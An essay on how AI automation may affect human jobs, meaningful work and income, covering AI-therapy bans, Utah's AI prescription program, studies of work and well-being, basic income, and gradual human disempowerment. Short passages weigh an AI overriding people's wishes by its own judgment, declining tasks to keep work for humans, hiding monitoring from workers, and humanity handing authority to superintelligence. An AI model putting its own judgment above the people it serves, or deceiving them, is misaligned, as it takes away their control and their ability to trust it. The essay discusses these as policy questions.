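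The reasons for these bans are mixed. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department that licenses therapists, told Newsday that therapy takes empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, "none of which AI can truly replicate right now." His "right now" leaves open the possibility that AI might replicate them later. Clinical judgment is judged by its results, and machines will presumably get better at it. Empathy may last longer as a reason if it means sharing a feeling, but clients could then choose to pay for it without a law.

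Rules that require human involvement don't always create much work. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right to human intervention in some important decisions that a computer makes alone, such as refusing a loan. A bank can comply with one reviewer for thousands of refusals if few customers appeal. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court ruled that only a work with a human author can have copyright. The ruling doesn't stop anyone from selling what a machine wrote.

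### What is a signature worth?

A person who signs off on a machine's work is paid to check that the work is right and to accept liability if it isn't. Catalini and colleagues dispute Restrepo's claim that nobody would miss human workers after AGI, because they expect human checking to become scarce. Computing power keeps making tasks cheaper to do, but checking them takes human time, which doesn't get cheaper.

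Suppose an AI prepares a firm's accounts and an accountant charges $100 to check them. One set in 100 contains an error that causes $50,000 of damage, and the accountant would catch it. Skipping the check costs $500 on average, so the accountant is worth hiring. But if lenders and customers suffer nine tenths of the damage, the firm expects to lose only $50 and skips the check. Catalini and colleagues worry about this, and want liability rules that make firms pay for all the harm they cause.

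Such rules would keep the accountant employed only while the AI makes enough mistakes. If errors fell to one in 10,000, skipping the accountant's check would cost $5 on average, so even a firm that had to pay for all the damage would skip it.

Catalini and colleagues list three kinds of work in which people would keep an advantage: checking AI's output and accepting liability for it, settling conflicts between values, and acting in situations without precedent. They call these roles both powerful and precarious. One danger is that few people will learn to do them. Research they cite found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 16 percent relative to others. Another danger, which they call the Codifier's Curse, is that experts' corrections become the data that trains their replacements. Doctronic's proposal to Utah includes a plan to feed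 clinical outcomes back into the AI's training.

The essay *The task is not the job*, from the newsletter Silicon Continent, is more confident that human sign-off will persist. It argues that organizations need people who can be "sued, fired, or publicly blamed" when things go wrong, and that people accept decisions they dislike if someone accountable made them. It predicts that this need will support more jobs than customers' preference for human service will. It accepts that AI could in principle gain the same standing, but notes that the courts, registries and licensing systems behind human accountability took centuries to build.

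That estimate may be too slow, because courts already hold companies liable, and a company can own an AI. A victim can sue the owner for compensation whether or not a human manager approved the decision. Firing someone sends a signal that a machine's owner can't easily copy, but an organization needs only a few people senior enough for their dismissal to matter.

In Utah's program, every AI prescription carries a licensed doctor's name. But the Doctronic agreement exempts that doctor from certain kinds of professional discipline if they relied on the AI, served only as the named prescriber, and had no direct contact with the patient. The exemption seems fair, since it would be harsh to punish someone for a decision they never saw. But a doctor's signature adds little if the doctor hasn't checked the decision and won't face discipline for it.

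Most of the protection comes from liability rules. Patients can still sue, and the companies must carry malpractice cover or set aside their own funds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. If one renewal in a million led to a $1 million claim, insuring each renewal would cost about $1, whether or not it had a doctor's name on it.

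If the person who signs off on a superintelligence's work can't judge it at all, as would usually be the case, the signature is worthless as a check. It might still matter as a ceremony, like a head of state signing a law that parliament has passed, but only a few people could make a living from it.

### Who pays

Reserving a task for people usually makes it more expensive. Doctronic charges $4 for an AI prescription renewal and $39 for a video visit with a doctor, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A patient who needed a visit for each of four renewals a year would pay $140 more. The usual gap is smaller, because doctors often renew prescriptions without seeing the patient. But patients, insurers or taxpayers still have to pay the difference, and some patients who would have paid $4 will go without their medicine.

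Occupational licensing has long worked this way. It keeps out both incompetent and cheap providers, and keeping out the cheap ones benefits those who already have a license. Illinois's announcement of its law, as quoted by Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), listed protecting the jobs of thousands of behavioral health providers among the law's aims. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) names three sponsors of a similar California bill, including the state's associations of psychologists and of family therapists. The professions may be right that today's chatbots are dangerous, but they would still benefit from a ban if the chatbots were safe.

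Licensing also forces a choice between good pay and many jobs. If anyone could become a therapist after a short course, many people who had lost other work would do so, and pay would fall. If the state admitted only a few, they could earn a lot, but the rest would have to find something else to do.

Work reserved for people in one place can also move to places that don't reserve it. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have set up programs like Utah's for testing AI under relaxed rules, and a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025 would let AI developers apply for waivers of up to ten years from federal rules, according to Hooper Lundy. A ban may not work even in the state that passes it. The therapy app Ash tells Illinois users that the law has banned apps like it while leaving unregulated chatbots alone, Newsday reports. Its maker has an obvious interest in this claim, but it is hard to stop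 people from talking to general-purpose chatbots about their personal problems.

Judges and legislators are much safer from this kind of competition. A chatbot in another country can give good advice, but it can't dissolve a marriage or pass a budget, because these acts have force only if the law recognizes whoever performs them. The easiest roles to reserve are therefore those whose authority comes from the law, and there are few of them.

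### How many jobs?

The United States has very roughly 30,000 judges, half a million elected officials (most of them part-time), a few hundred thousand clergy, a million doctors and 1.3 million active-duty service members. Banks and regulators also rely on the signatures of accountants and auditors, who number 1.6 million according to Silicon Continent. Together these groups make up nearly 5 million people, or about 3 percent of American workers.

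Even this estimate is too high, because it counts whole jobs when only part of each would be reserved. Most soldiers never authorize an attack, and most accountants never sign an audit. If the reserved work took a tenth of these people's current hours, it would equal about half a million full-time jobs, or 0.3 percent of the total. Utah's doctors would do an even smaller share if they ended up checking only one renewal in 20.

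The number could be much larger if governments reserved hands-on work for people as well as decisions. School teachers and registered nurses together number roughly 7 million Americans, more than everyone in the first count. Parents might well support a law that kept a human teacher in every classroom, but the law would last only if they kept supporting it, and paying for it, after seeing children in the next state learn more from a machine.

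## What does paid work give people besides income?

In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and two colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian town whose textile mill had closed. The townspeople had far more free time, yet borrowed fewer library books. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one woman who missed more than her wages: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive."

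Jahoda later argued that, besides income, a job gives people daily structure, contact outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. People can find all five without a wage, though pay often helps.

| What a job supplies | Where else people find it | What pay adds |
|---|---|---|
| Structured time | Classes, choirs, religious services | A reason to turn up on a bad day |
| Contact | Clubs, neighbors | Company that people wouldn't have chosen |
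| Shared purpose | Volunteering, campaigns | A sign that somebody wants the result |
| Status | Sport, scholarship, local office | A position that strangers recognize |
| Regular activity | Gardening, raising children | Pressure to keep going |

People also like to be needed, which overlaps with shared purpose but isn't on Jahoda's list. Being needed doesn't require a wage either, since babies need their parents. But superintelligence threatens it more than the other benefits of work. A choir can still meet every Tuesday when machines do all the useful work, but someone whose work a machine could do better may find it hard to feel needed. Restrepo was referring to this when he predicted that nobody would miss human workers after AGI.

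### The same money, with and without a job

The people of Marienthal had lost their income as well as their jobs, so their misery doesn't show how much they missed the work itself. Comparing workers with the unemployed has another problem, because depression can cause job loss as well as result from it.

Hussam and colleagues avoided both problems with an experiment on 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where refugees can't legally hold formal jobs. They randomly assigned parts of the camps to three groups. The first group had an eight-week part-time job that paid about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. The second received the same money for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and the third received 50 taka for the survey. The job was to walk around the neighborhood four times a day, three days a week, and tally what 15 neighbors were doing. It took about two and a half hours a day.

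The job raised an index of well-being, covering depression, stress and self-worth, by 0.21 units compared with the third group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. The job reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, while a year-long counseling program for Rohingya mothers had reduced it by 0.15.

After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work and tested how little pay they would accept. About 70 percent were willing to work for nothing. About 55 percent would do so even if it meant turning down a short survey that paid 200 taka, more than they had earned in a day.

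Structure and contact, the first two items on Jahoda's list, explain little of the benefit. Giving some workers a calendar of their workdays in advance made no difference to how they felt. Workers had slightly more conversations than people who got only cash, but the extra conversations took place on their days off. The clearest difference was in how valuable people felt to their families. Men with the job ranked themselves higher within the family, and men who got only cash ranked themselves lower. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases.

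The men may have felt valuable because they had earned money their families badly needed. If so, the job would do much less for them in a world where machines provided for every family. But most of the workers were willing to work a final week without pay, which suggests that they didn't value the job only for the money.

Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results to other places and kinds of work. The refugees they studied had almost nothing to do and spent about eight hours a day napping, sitting idle or otherwise at leisure. The job was also light, with an easygoing employer. People without work in a rich society would have many more ways to fill their days.

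### People who could afford to work less

Lottery winners show what people do when they need their wages less. In a 2005 survey of Swedish winners, *Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009) found that fewer than 12 percent had quit their jobs. About 24 percent had taken unpaid full-time leave and 16 percent had cut their hours, but 62 percent had done none of these.

Tax records show a similar pattern. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues followed about 201,000 Swedish lottery players. Winning $140,000 reduced a person's yearly earnings by about 5.5 percent of average earnings, and the effect lasted more than ten years. Americans seem to cut back more. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) estimate that each extra dollar of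 unearned income lowers a household's earnings by about 50 cents.

Lottery winners' decisions to keep working don't show that most people would keep working if they didn't have to. A $140,000 prize was only about six years of a typical Swede's disposable income, so a 35-year-old winner still needed a job. Winners also had careers to protect, and most of their friends were at work all day.

The refugees would give up money to work a few hours, while lottery winners give up money to work less. Both make sense if the first few hours of work each week are worth much more to people than the last few. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (Kamerāde et al., 2019) found evidence of this in a large British survey. People with up to eight hours of paid work a week had better mental health than people with none, and longer hours brought no further improvement. The study couldn't assign hours at random,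 so healthier people may simply have been more likely to find work. But if eight hours is enough, five people could share one full-time job and each get the mental health benefit.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied a program that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. The nonprofit OpenResearch helped run the program, and a control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. The larger payments raised household income by about 40 percent. They reduced the share of recipients with jobs by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week.

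Recipients spent the extra time mostly on leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills. Their well-being rose in the first year and then fell back to the level of the control group.

A German trial had much more positive results. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 107 people who received 1,200 euros a month for three years were more satisfied with their lives, and their sense of purpose was 0.25 standard deviations stronger. They also slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. Most of the improvement in well-being remained 18 months after the payments stopped.

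Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the German payments had a larger effect because recipients lived alone when the trial began and controlled all of the money, whereas the American households had three members on average. Germany also has a stronger safety net. But the German recipients were no less likely to be in the labor force than the control group, and the researchers think this probably contributed to their well-being. So the trial shows that money can add to people's sense of purpose while they work, but it provides little evidence about whether money could replace work. In both countries the payments were due to end after three years, which gave recipients a reason to keep a job.

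### Unemployed or retired

Unemployment hurts partly because other people expect the unemployed to work. *Changing Identity* (Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, 2014) tested this using a long-running German survey. Unemployed people who reached retirement became considerably more satisfied with life, even though they still had no job and their daily lives hardly changed. The paper attributes this to retirees no longer falling short of what society expects of them.

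In a 2003 study of Britain, the economist Andrew Clark found that unemployment did less harm to people's well-being where more of those around them were also out of work. If nobody had a job, there would be no shame in not having one, so studies of today's unemployed probably exaggerate how bad life without work would be.

Studies of contented retirees, by contrast, may lead us to overestimate how well people would do without paid work. Most retirees can feel that they earned their rest through decades of work, but someone who grows up knowing that nobody will ever need their labor can't. Retirees are also old, and what makes a decade pleasant at 70 may not be enough for an entire adult life.

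### Courtiers, ladies and villagers

Some groups have spent their whole lives without paid work, or without caring much about it. In her 2026 essay for Asterisk magazine, *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier examines three of them and doesn't much like what she finds.

Courtiers at Versailles had wealth and leisure, and used them to fight over rank. The duc de Saint-Simon spent much of his life on disputes such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. In 1984, the sociologist Susan Ostrander described a gentler case, in which upper-class women in a Midwestern city raised money for operas and hospitals. Few of them cared much whether their work achieved anything, and one told Ostrander, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying."

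The third group, Italian Americans in Boston's West End in the 1950s, did have jobs but took no pride in them. They built their lives around relatives and childhood friends. They were warm and loyal but suspicious of outsiders, and a boy who wanted an office job might face merciless bullying.

Collier accepts that people can live meaningful lives without work, but she argues that they need the respect of their peers. In all three groups, respect came from belonging, so members put great effort into policing who belonged and how they behaved. A job lets people earn respect for what they do rather than for belonging, and Collier fears that without work people will become more clannish. American workers who returned to work after the pandemic lockdowns told the anthropologist Claudia Strauss that they liked feeling competent and useful, even in quite ordinary jobs.

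The three groups are weak evidence for this, as Collier partly concedes. The courtiers inherited centuries of feudal rank and depended on the king's favor for land and positions, so flattery was a way to earn a living. West Enders who wanted careers had already moved away, and those who stayed had good reason to distrust bosses and politicians.

A more basic difficulty is that people can earn respect for what they do without being paid for it. Chess players, amateur astronomers and volunteer firefighters win respect for skill and results, whoever their parents are. Collier's argument would then support clubs and contests open to anyone more than it supports wages. Paid work may still spread respect more widely, since a competent waiter is useful even if a thousand others are better, while a mediocre chess player mostly loses. But paid work would lose that advantage if a superintelligence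 did the waiter's job.

### Leisure, games and purpose

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and might work 15 hours a week. Humanity's permanent problem would then be how to use its freedom to live well. Incomes have grown about as much as Keynes expected, but a full-time job still takes around 40 hours a week. People chose to buy more and compete with one another instead of taking most of the gain as free time.

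That is a good objection to Keynes's forecast, but it matters less here, because superintelligence could take away the choice. Keynes himself raised a more worrying one. He thought that most of the idle rich of his day, who had an income but "no associations or duties or ties," had failed disastrously at leisure. If that was why they failed, they lacked obligations to other people, which people can have without a salary.

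The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), arguing that we should welcome the end of work because most jobs are bad for people and getting worse. Surveys don't settle whether he is right about jobs. About 85 percent of Americans tell the Pew Research Center that they are somewhat or completely satisfied with their jobs, according to Collier. But *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) cites a Gallup finding that 65 percent of US employees don't feel engaged at work.

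Danaher is more worried about what happens outside work. If machines also make the discoveries and solve the moral problems, people's efforts will no longer make much difference to the world. He proposes a life built around games, broadly defined to include sport, crafts and invented worlds. Players accept obstacles they could have avoided, such as having to use a stick to get a ball into a hole. They can still develop skills, achieve difficult things and treat one another well.

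The trouble with games is that nobody else needs you to win. A golfer may be as skilled as a surgeon, but the surgeon saves lives. The refugees' experience suggests that being needed matters to people, since their gains went along with feeling valuable to their families. Danaher can reply that people who spend their days on games will still have children and friends who need them, which is a strong reply if machines don't take over the roles of parent and friend.

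In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the loss of our jobs shallow redundancy. Under what he calls deep redundancy, effort becomes pointless in the rest of life too. For example, nobody needs to exercise if a pill keeps them fit, and parents may wonder whether to read to their child if a robot does it better.

Bostrom replies that pleasure, rich experience and absorbing activities would still be available, and that some purposes would remain because they require a particular person's effort. People can set themselves such goals or get them from others. For example, a grandmother may want her grandson to sing at her birthday, and a better singer could not replace him.

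Goals that people set themselves may feel hollow when they can drop them without consequence. A climb is hard to take seriously if a helicopter is waiting beside you to carry you to the top. Some mountaineers would enjoy the climb anyway, and cable cars haven't ended hiking. But the objection applies much less to the grandson's purpose. He can't drop it just by changing his mind, because his grandmother would still be disappointed.

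### When is work meaningful?

The grandson's case suggests a definition of meaningful work that still applies when machines are better at everything. Work is meaningful if doing it well depends on the worker's own skill or judgment, and if someone else would lose something worth having if a machine took over.

The definition doesn't mention pay, so it also covers raising children and running a choir. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) similarly separates the loss of paid tasks from the loss of roles that people value. Feeling useful is not enough to meet the definition. Ostrander's volunteer, who enjoyed the illusion, would have had meaningful work only if the opera or the hospital had been worse off without her.

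People may reasonably want work that fails the test. In the model of Korinek and Juelfs, someone who enjoys a job enough should keep doing it even if it produces nothing. They also expect that society could eventually find better ways than jobs to provide structure and connection. (Whether governments should subsidize jobs for the sake of those benefits is a separate question.)

Nursing is clearly meaningful work today. If robots gave injections and noticed infections better than any human, those parts of the job would no longer be meaningful for a nurse to do, because patients would lose nothing by having a robot do them and might be safer. Sitting with a frightened patient who wants a person there would still be meaningful, and it takes skill to do well. So nursing could remain meaningful for some nurses and some hours of the day, depending on what patients want. If patients on a ward preferred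 robots, a law that kept human nurses there would protect their jobs without making the work meaningful.

Good conversation takes judgment, so a hired companion's work can offer more than income if the client wants that particular person's company and would miss it. But a lonely client partly wants to be liked, and a companion who needs the money has a reason to pretend. If everyone already had a comfortable income, a companion who kept coming back would be giving better evidence of affection. A companion whose employer only wants to impress the neighbors has a much weaker claim to being needed, since the employer would lose only a little status.

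A ceremonial official, such as a registrar who conducts weddings, can be indispensable without doing meaningful work. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that can't run unless a worker switches on the machines every morning. Everyone depends on that worker, but the task takes no skill or judgment. Similarly, an official who only stamps certificates is needed only because the law requires it. If the law changed and couples were just as happy with a machine's stamp, nobody would lose anything. But many couples want a member of their community to witness their promise. A registrar who gets to know them and writes a speech that suits the occasion is doing meaningful work, even if a machine could have written a better one.

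## Would aligned AI preserve meaningful work or only income?

Aligned AI reliably does what people want, but people want different things as customers, workers and citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" to mean how well a system satisfies what humans want, "individually or collectively." An AI that gave people what they wanted individually might end a kind of work that the same people collectively wanted to keep.

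### Four ways to tell what someone wants

A piano teacher whose son needs help with algebra might choose an AI tutor that costs ten cents an hour over a human who costs $40. If other parents make the same choice for piano lessons, she loses her pupils. She wanted cheap tutoring, but she also wanted to be needed as a teacher. How an AI helps her depends on whether it acts on what she buys or on evidence of what she wants from her work.

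| What the AI acts on | What it would learn about her | What would happen to human teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | She hired the cheap tutor | It disappears wherever AI is cheaper and good enough |
| Stated wishes | She says children should learn from people | It survives, if she and others mean what they say |
| Considered judgment | On reflection, she wants human teachers for music but not for algebra | Some of it survives |
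| Collective decisions | Her town voted to keep human teachers | It survives in public schools, and taxpayers pay for it |

Purchases are good evidence of what people want because people have to give something up to make them. But purchases give more weight to people with more money, and none to someone who has lost their wages and has no other income. The teacher also can't buy what she wants most, a town where other people's children still take lessons from human teachers.

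People can say they want human work without having to pay for it. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, readers who said they would pay more for human writing didn't do so when they had the chance. An AI that kept human teachers because people spoke well of them might be preserving a service that few would pay for.

An AI could instead act on what the teacher would want if she knew more and had time to think. People do misjudge how much work is good for them. Korinek and Juelfs describe someone who spends lonely, unstructured days but would be happier with a job's routine, and a hard worker who believes work makes him happy but would be happier spending time with his family. Considered judgment might therefore favor less work as easily as more. But somebody has to work out what the teacher would think on reflection, and an AI that overruled her on those grounds could be wrong. A superintelligence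 that talked the matter over with her first could probably lead her to almost any conclusion.

Votes count everyone equally and can settle questions that no single purchase can, but the result may depend on how the question is posed. Suppose 100 people work in ten trades, with ten people in each. Automating a trade saves everyone 1, but each of its workers loses work they valued at 15. If the town votes on one trade at a time, 90 people gain and ten lose each time, so the town automates every trade. By the end, each person has saved 10 and lost 15. If the town had instead held a single vote on whether to automate all ten trades, everyone would have voted to keep them.

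### When everyone switches

Serving each buyer individually can leave all of them worse off, even if they all know exactly what they want. Suppose 100 people use human services, and each would save $10 by switching to AI. Each switch also removes some human work that all 100 valued having around, perhaps a way to be useful or a shop where neighbors meet. Suppose the loss from each switch is worth $0.20 to each of them. If everyone switches, each person saves $10 but loses $20 in value.

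| People who switch | Effect on each person who switched | Effect on each person who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.8 | −0.2 |
| 50 | 0 | −10 |
| 100 | −10 | (nobody left) |

A person who switches is 9.8 better off than if they had stayed, whatever the others do, so all 100 switch. Each then saves 10 but loses 20, and is 10 worse off than before anyone switched. This could happen even if each had an AI assistant that was perfectly aligned with its user and gave correct advice.

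The 0.2 has to be more than lost wages. If a barber loses $10 in pay and his customers keep it, they could pay him back and nobody would be worse off. The size of the loss also matters, since the group would gain from switching if everyone lost less than 0.1 from each switch. Nobody has measured this loss for a real service. It could even be negative, because work also crowds the roads and feeds competition for status, as Korinek and Juelfs point out. But market prices don't reflect such effects, whether good or bad. Companies may automate jobs that benefit a whole community because they don't bear the community's loss, and workers may accept a payout to stop working without considering what others lose.

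An AI that served the group could warn everyone, but each person would still gain 9.8 by switching. It could also arrange an agreement to stay with human services. If 60 people signed and the other 40 switched, each signer would lose 8, which is better than losing 10. But each of the 40 who switched would gain 2, so everyone would rather be one of them. Unless nearly everyone signed voluntarily, the group would need some kind of compulsion.

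A charge can be a less harsh form of compulsion than a ban. Suppose ten of the 100 people are housebound and save 50 instead of 10 by switching. A ban would take that saving away from them. A charge of 19.8 per switch, equal to the harm each switch does to the other 99 people, would let the ten switch and stop the other 90. Sharing the money equally would give each person 1.98, almost exactly what they lose from the ten switches.

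Even a well-designed charge restricts people who may not believe that the loss of human roles harms them. Korinek and Juelfs observe that people disagree widely about the social benefits of work, and that letting some impose their view on others conflicts with liberal ideas of freedom. A vote would make the charge more legitimate, but people who voted against it would still have to pay.

### Leaving work to people on purpose

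*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job disruption. That would give people time to adjust. An aligned superintelligence could also hold back permanently by declining tasks that people wanted to keep, even though it could do them itself.

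Competition would make it difficult for AI to leave work to people. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to companies that don't. Similarly, if one AI held back, its customers would mostly go to another, so nearly every capable system would have to hold back, or customers would have to prefer systems that did. People would also have to keep learning the work, and Kulveit and colleagues note that companies and individuals stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. A student would need to trust that AI would still be leaving the task to people 30 years later.

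Some work might remain without anyone intending to preserve it. Restrepo raises the possibility that compute will go to problems such as mastering fusion energy and defending against asteroids, leaving large parts of today's labor market as they are. People doing that work would still save the economy some compute, however little. By contrast, work that an AI left to people out of kindness would cost others more than having the AI do it.

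Leaving a job to a person might also fail to give them meaningful work. Suppose a hospital's AI leaves a person to check the medicines. If the AI watches and corrects every mistake, nothing depends on the person. If it doesn't, patients suffer for the sake of somebody's job. The AI could hide that it was watching, but the worker's sense of being needed would then rest on a deception, and an honest AI would have to admit it if the worker asked.

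### Who would miss human work?

Restrepo expects that nobody would miss human workers after AGI, because in his model the output lost when people stop working roughly equals their wages. If wages were 1 percent of all income and half of all workers quit, output would fall by half a percent. An economy growing by 10 percent a year would make that up in less than three weeks.

Even today, when one cashier quits, the effect on the economy is too small to find in the national accounts. Most people feel needed because of their colleagues, pupils or regular customers, who might still miss them after AGI. People who take pride in belonging to a workforce that keeps everyone fed would lose more if that whole workforce became dispensable.

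In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo complains that people in the AI industry treat the end of human labor almost as a given but have few satisfying answers to how people might remain useful to one another. Games are a partial answer. A footballer's 21 fellow players need her to turn up, even if nobody needs her to win. A robot could take her place, but the others may want to play against people.

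Care could also remain meaningful human work, at least when someone wants a particular person. A man going through a divorce may want to talk to a friend who knew the couple, however wise a machine's advice would be. The need for human care is less secure than the need for human players, because Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to compete with people even as companions.

Self-government needs people by definition, however well a machine might run a town.

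When people play, care for friends or vote, an AI can hold back without making anyone else worse off. A chess player who tells an AI not to suggest moves gets what she wants. But people mostly do these things without pay, so they would need an income from somewhere else.

### Paying people or employing them

Governments could try to secure people's incomes, their work or both.

| Measure | What it gives people | What it depends on |
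|---|---|---|
| Shares in companies | Income from ownership | Getting shares to people without savings |
| Public claims on compute or land | A dividend | Governments that keep paying it |
| Basic income | Cash with no conditions | Taxes on something other than wages |
| Job subsidies or hiring mandates | A job and its pay | The job being worth doing |
| Shorter hours | Part of whatever work is left | Income from another source |
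| Reserved tasks | A job that machines can't take | Continuing public support |

Ownership is currently too uneven to support everyone. Korinek and Juelfs cite a 2019 survey in which 47 percent of American families had no money in the stock market, even indirectly. The median family's net worth equals only about two years of its income. As one remedy, they discuss a 2021 proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman to make large companies give shares to a public fund that pays every citizen a yearly dividend. Restrepo suggests treating compute itself as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. A tax on land has the advantage of not reducing the amount of land.

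Korinek and Juelfs favor starting a small basic income now and tying it to the share of national income that doesn't come from work. Suppose it starts at $100 a month, when that share is 40 percent. If output per person grew tenfold and the share rose to 99 percent, the payment would reach about $2,500 a month. It couldn't start that high, because paying every American even $1,000 a month in 2022 would have taken almost all of the federal government's revenue.

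The money may also be in different countries from the people who need it. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that paying everyone in the world just $100 a year would have cost $790 billion in 2022, about the combined earnings of the ten most profitable companies. No world government exists to collect the money, so people in countries without large AI companies might have to rely on foreign aid or philanthropy.

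Subsidizing jobs is harder to justify. Suppose a machine can do a job for $1,000 a year, a person needs $20,000 to live, and the government makes up the difference. If the government paid the person the same $19,000 whether or not they worked, the job would add only $1,000 for about 2,000 hours of work, or 50 cents an hour. Someone who loved the job would still do it at that wage, and anyone else would be better off with the free time.

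Korinek and Juelfs therefore see a case for subsidies only where work benefits other people or where workers underestimate how much it benefits them. The right subsidy equals the combined value of these two effects. They also consider requiring companies to hire a set number of people per million dollars of profit or pay a penalty. The penalty would largely set the wage, and companies would have a reason to offer enjoyable jobs because people would accept lower wages for them.

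A milder measure would be to stop favoring machines. Kulveit and colleagues point out that hiring a person brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, while AI has few equivalent costs. Removing that advantage would save jobs where people and machines cost nearly the same, but it would make little difference once machines cost a tenth as much.

A basic income can also improve the jobs that remain. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, people with income besides wages work less, so labor becomes scarcer, wages rise and workers can insist on better conditions. This effect would fade wherever the cost of machines capped wages, and last longer in work that only a human can do.

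In the same model, people choose shorter hours when they have other income. Sharing out the remaining jobs might also spread the mental health benefits that a few hours of work a week seem to bring. But the work would have to be worth doing, and neighbors and employers would have to stop treating short hours as a sign of failure.

For the long run, Korinek and Juelfs recommend a basic income with no work requirement. They want governments to present the end of work as humanity's well-earned retirement, and expect that it may take a new generation to accept this fully. Until then, they would support jobs for people who want them. Their plan is convincing for benefits that people can get from clubs and families instead of jobs, but less convincing for the loss in the switching example, because people with a comfortable basic income would still gain 9.8 each by switching.

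### Would the income last?

People who live on a basic income or small shareholdings depend on the government to keep paying that income and protecting those shares after it no longer needs their labor. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people today partly because neither can run without them. Companies try to please customers, who mostly have money because they work. Governments rely on workers to pay taxes and staff their offices, and workers can strike.

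If AI does the work instead, these pressures weaken even if nobody intends harm. A state that gets its money from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. Companies that replace workers get richer and can spend the money shaping laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. People can still vote and buy things, but those with less income have less influence as customers, and the companies' spending affects how people vote.

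Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or transfers, but a growing share of the economy serves purposes other than their own. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich, for example because machines outbid them for land and energy.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar danger the "intelligence curse" in a 2025 essay series that Restrepo cites. The name comes from the resource curse, in which some governments funded by oil revenue neglect their citizens' schooling and rights because the money comes in whether or not the citizens prosper.

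If the economy were a hundred times larger, supporting everyone would be cheap, since 1 percent of its output would give everyone today's average income. But being able to afford this doesn't give anyone a reason to do it. Several oil states have had plenty of money to support their poor citizens and spent it on other things.

Institutions can outlast the conditions that created them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its citizens have kept their rights and most of the benefits of the oil. Retired people in many rich countries have reliable pensions because they vote, even though they no longer work. But these cases aren't a full test, because governments and pensions still depend on somebody's labor. How people receive the money matters too. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, but in 2016 the governor halved it to help close a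 budget gap. Shares that people own outright would be harder to take away, partly because rich owners also want the law to protect property.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that people who expect AI to displace humans have been wrong so far, because they would have predicted far more joblessness by now if they had known what today's systems could do (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). That is evidence about the speed of the change, but it is weak evidence about what happens when machines are better at everything. Ball admitted that if companies run by AI began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go.

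*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues, which it describes as combining uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human influence. People who saw their incomes and influence shrinking might stop the progress while they still had the votes to do it, as many towns have tried to stop data centers. But they would have to notice in time, which is harder if they are getting richer.

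Whose wishes AI follows may matter more than any of this. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can protect the public by refusing orders. AI that obeyed only the ruler would remove that protection. But if AI refused to help anyone cancel elections or cut off people's incomes, the protection would be stronger, and people would be safer without bargaining power than they are with it today.

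Preserving people's bargaining power is another reason to keep some human work, separate from meaning. But subsidized jobs that nobody needs wouldn't help, because a strike would threaten no one. The only people with bargaining power would be those whose refusal could stop something, such as officers who must approve the use of force, and there would be few of them.

### Who directs the machines?

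In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should keep making the decisions at all. Teslo had described "handover," a view common among people building AI in San Francisco, in which humanity lets a benevolent AI direct its future. Teslo's essay quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

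Two weeks later, Mills (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also noted that Amodei had spoken of turning life-critical decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Everyone's income would then depend on an AI's judgment, though he added that this judgment could derive from human values.

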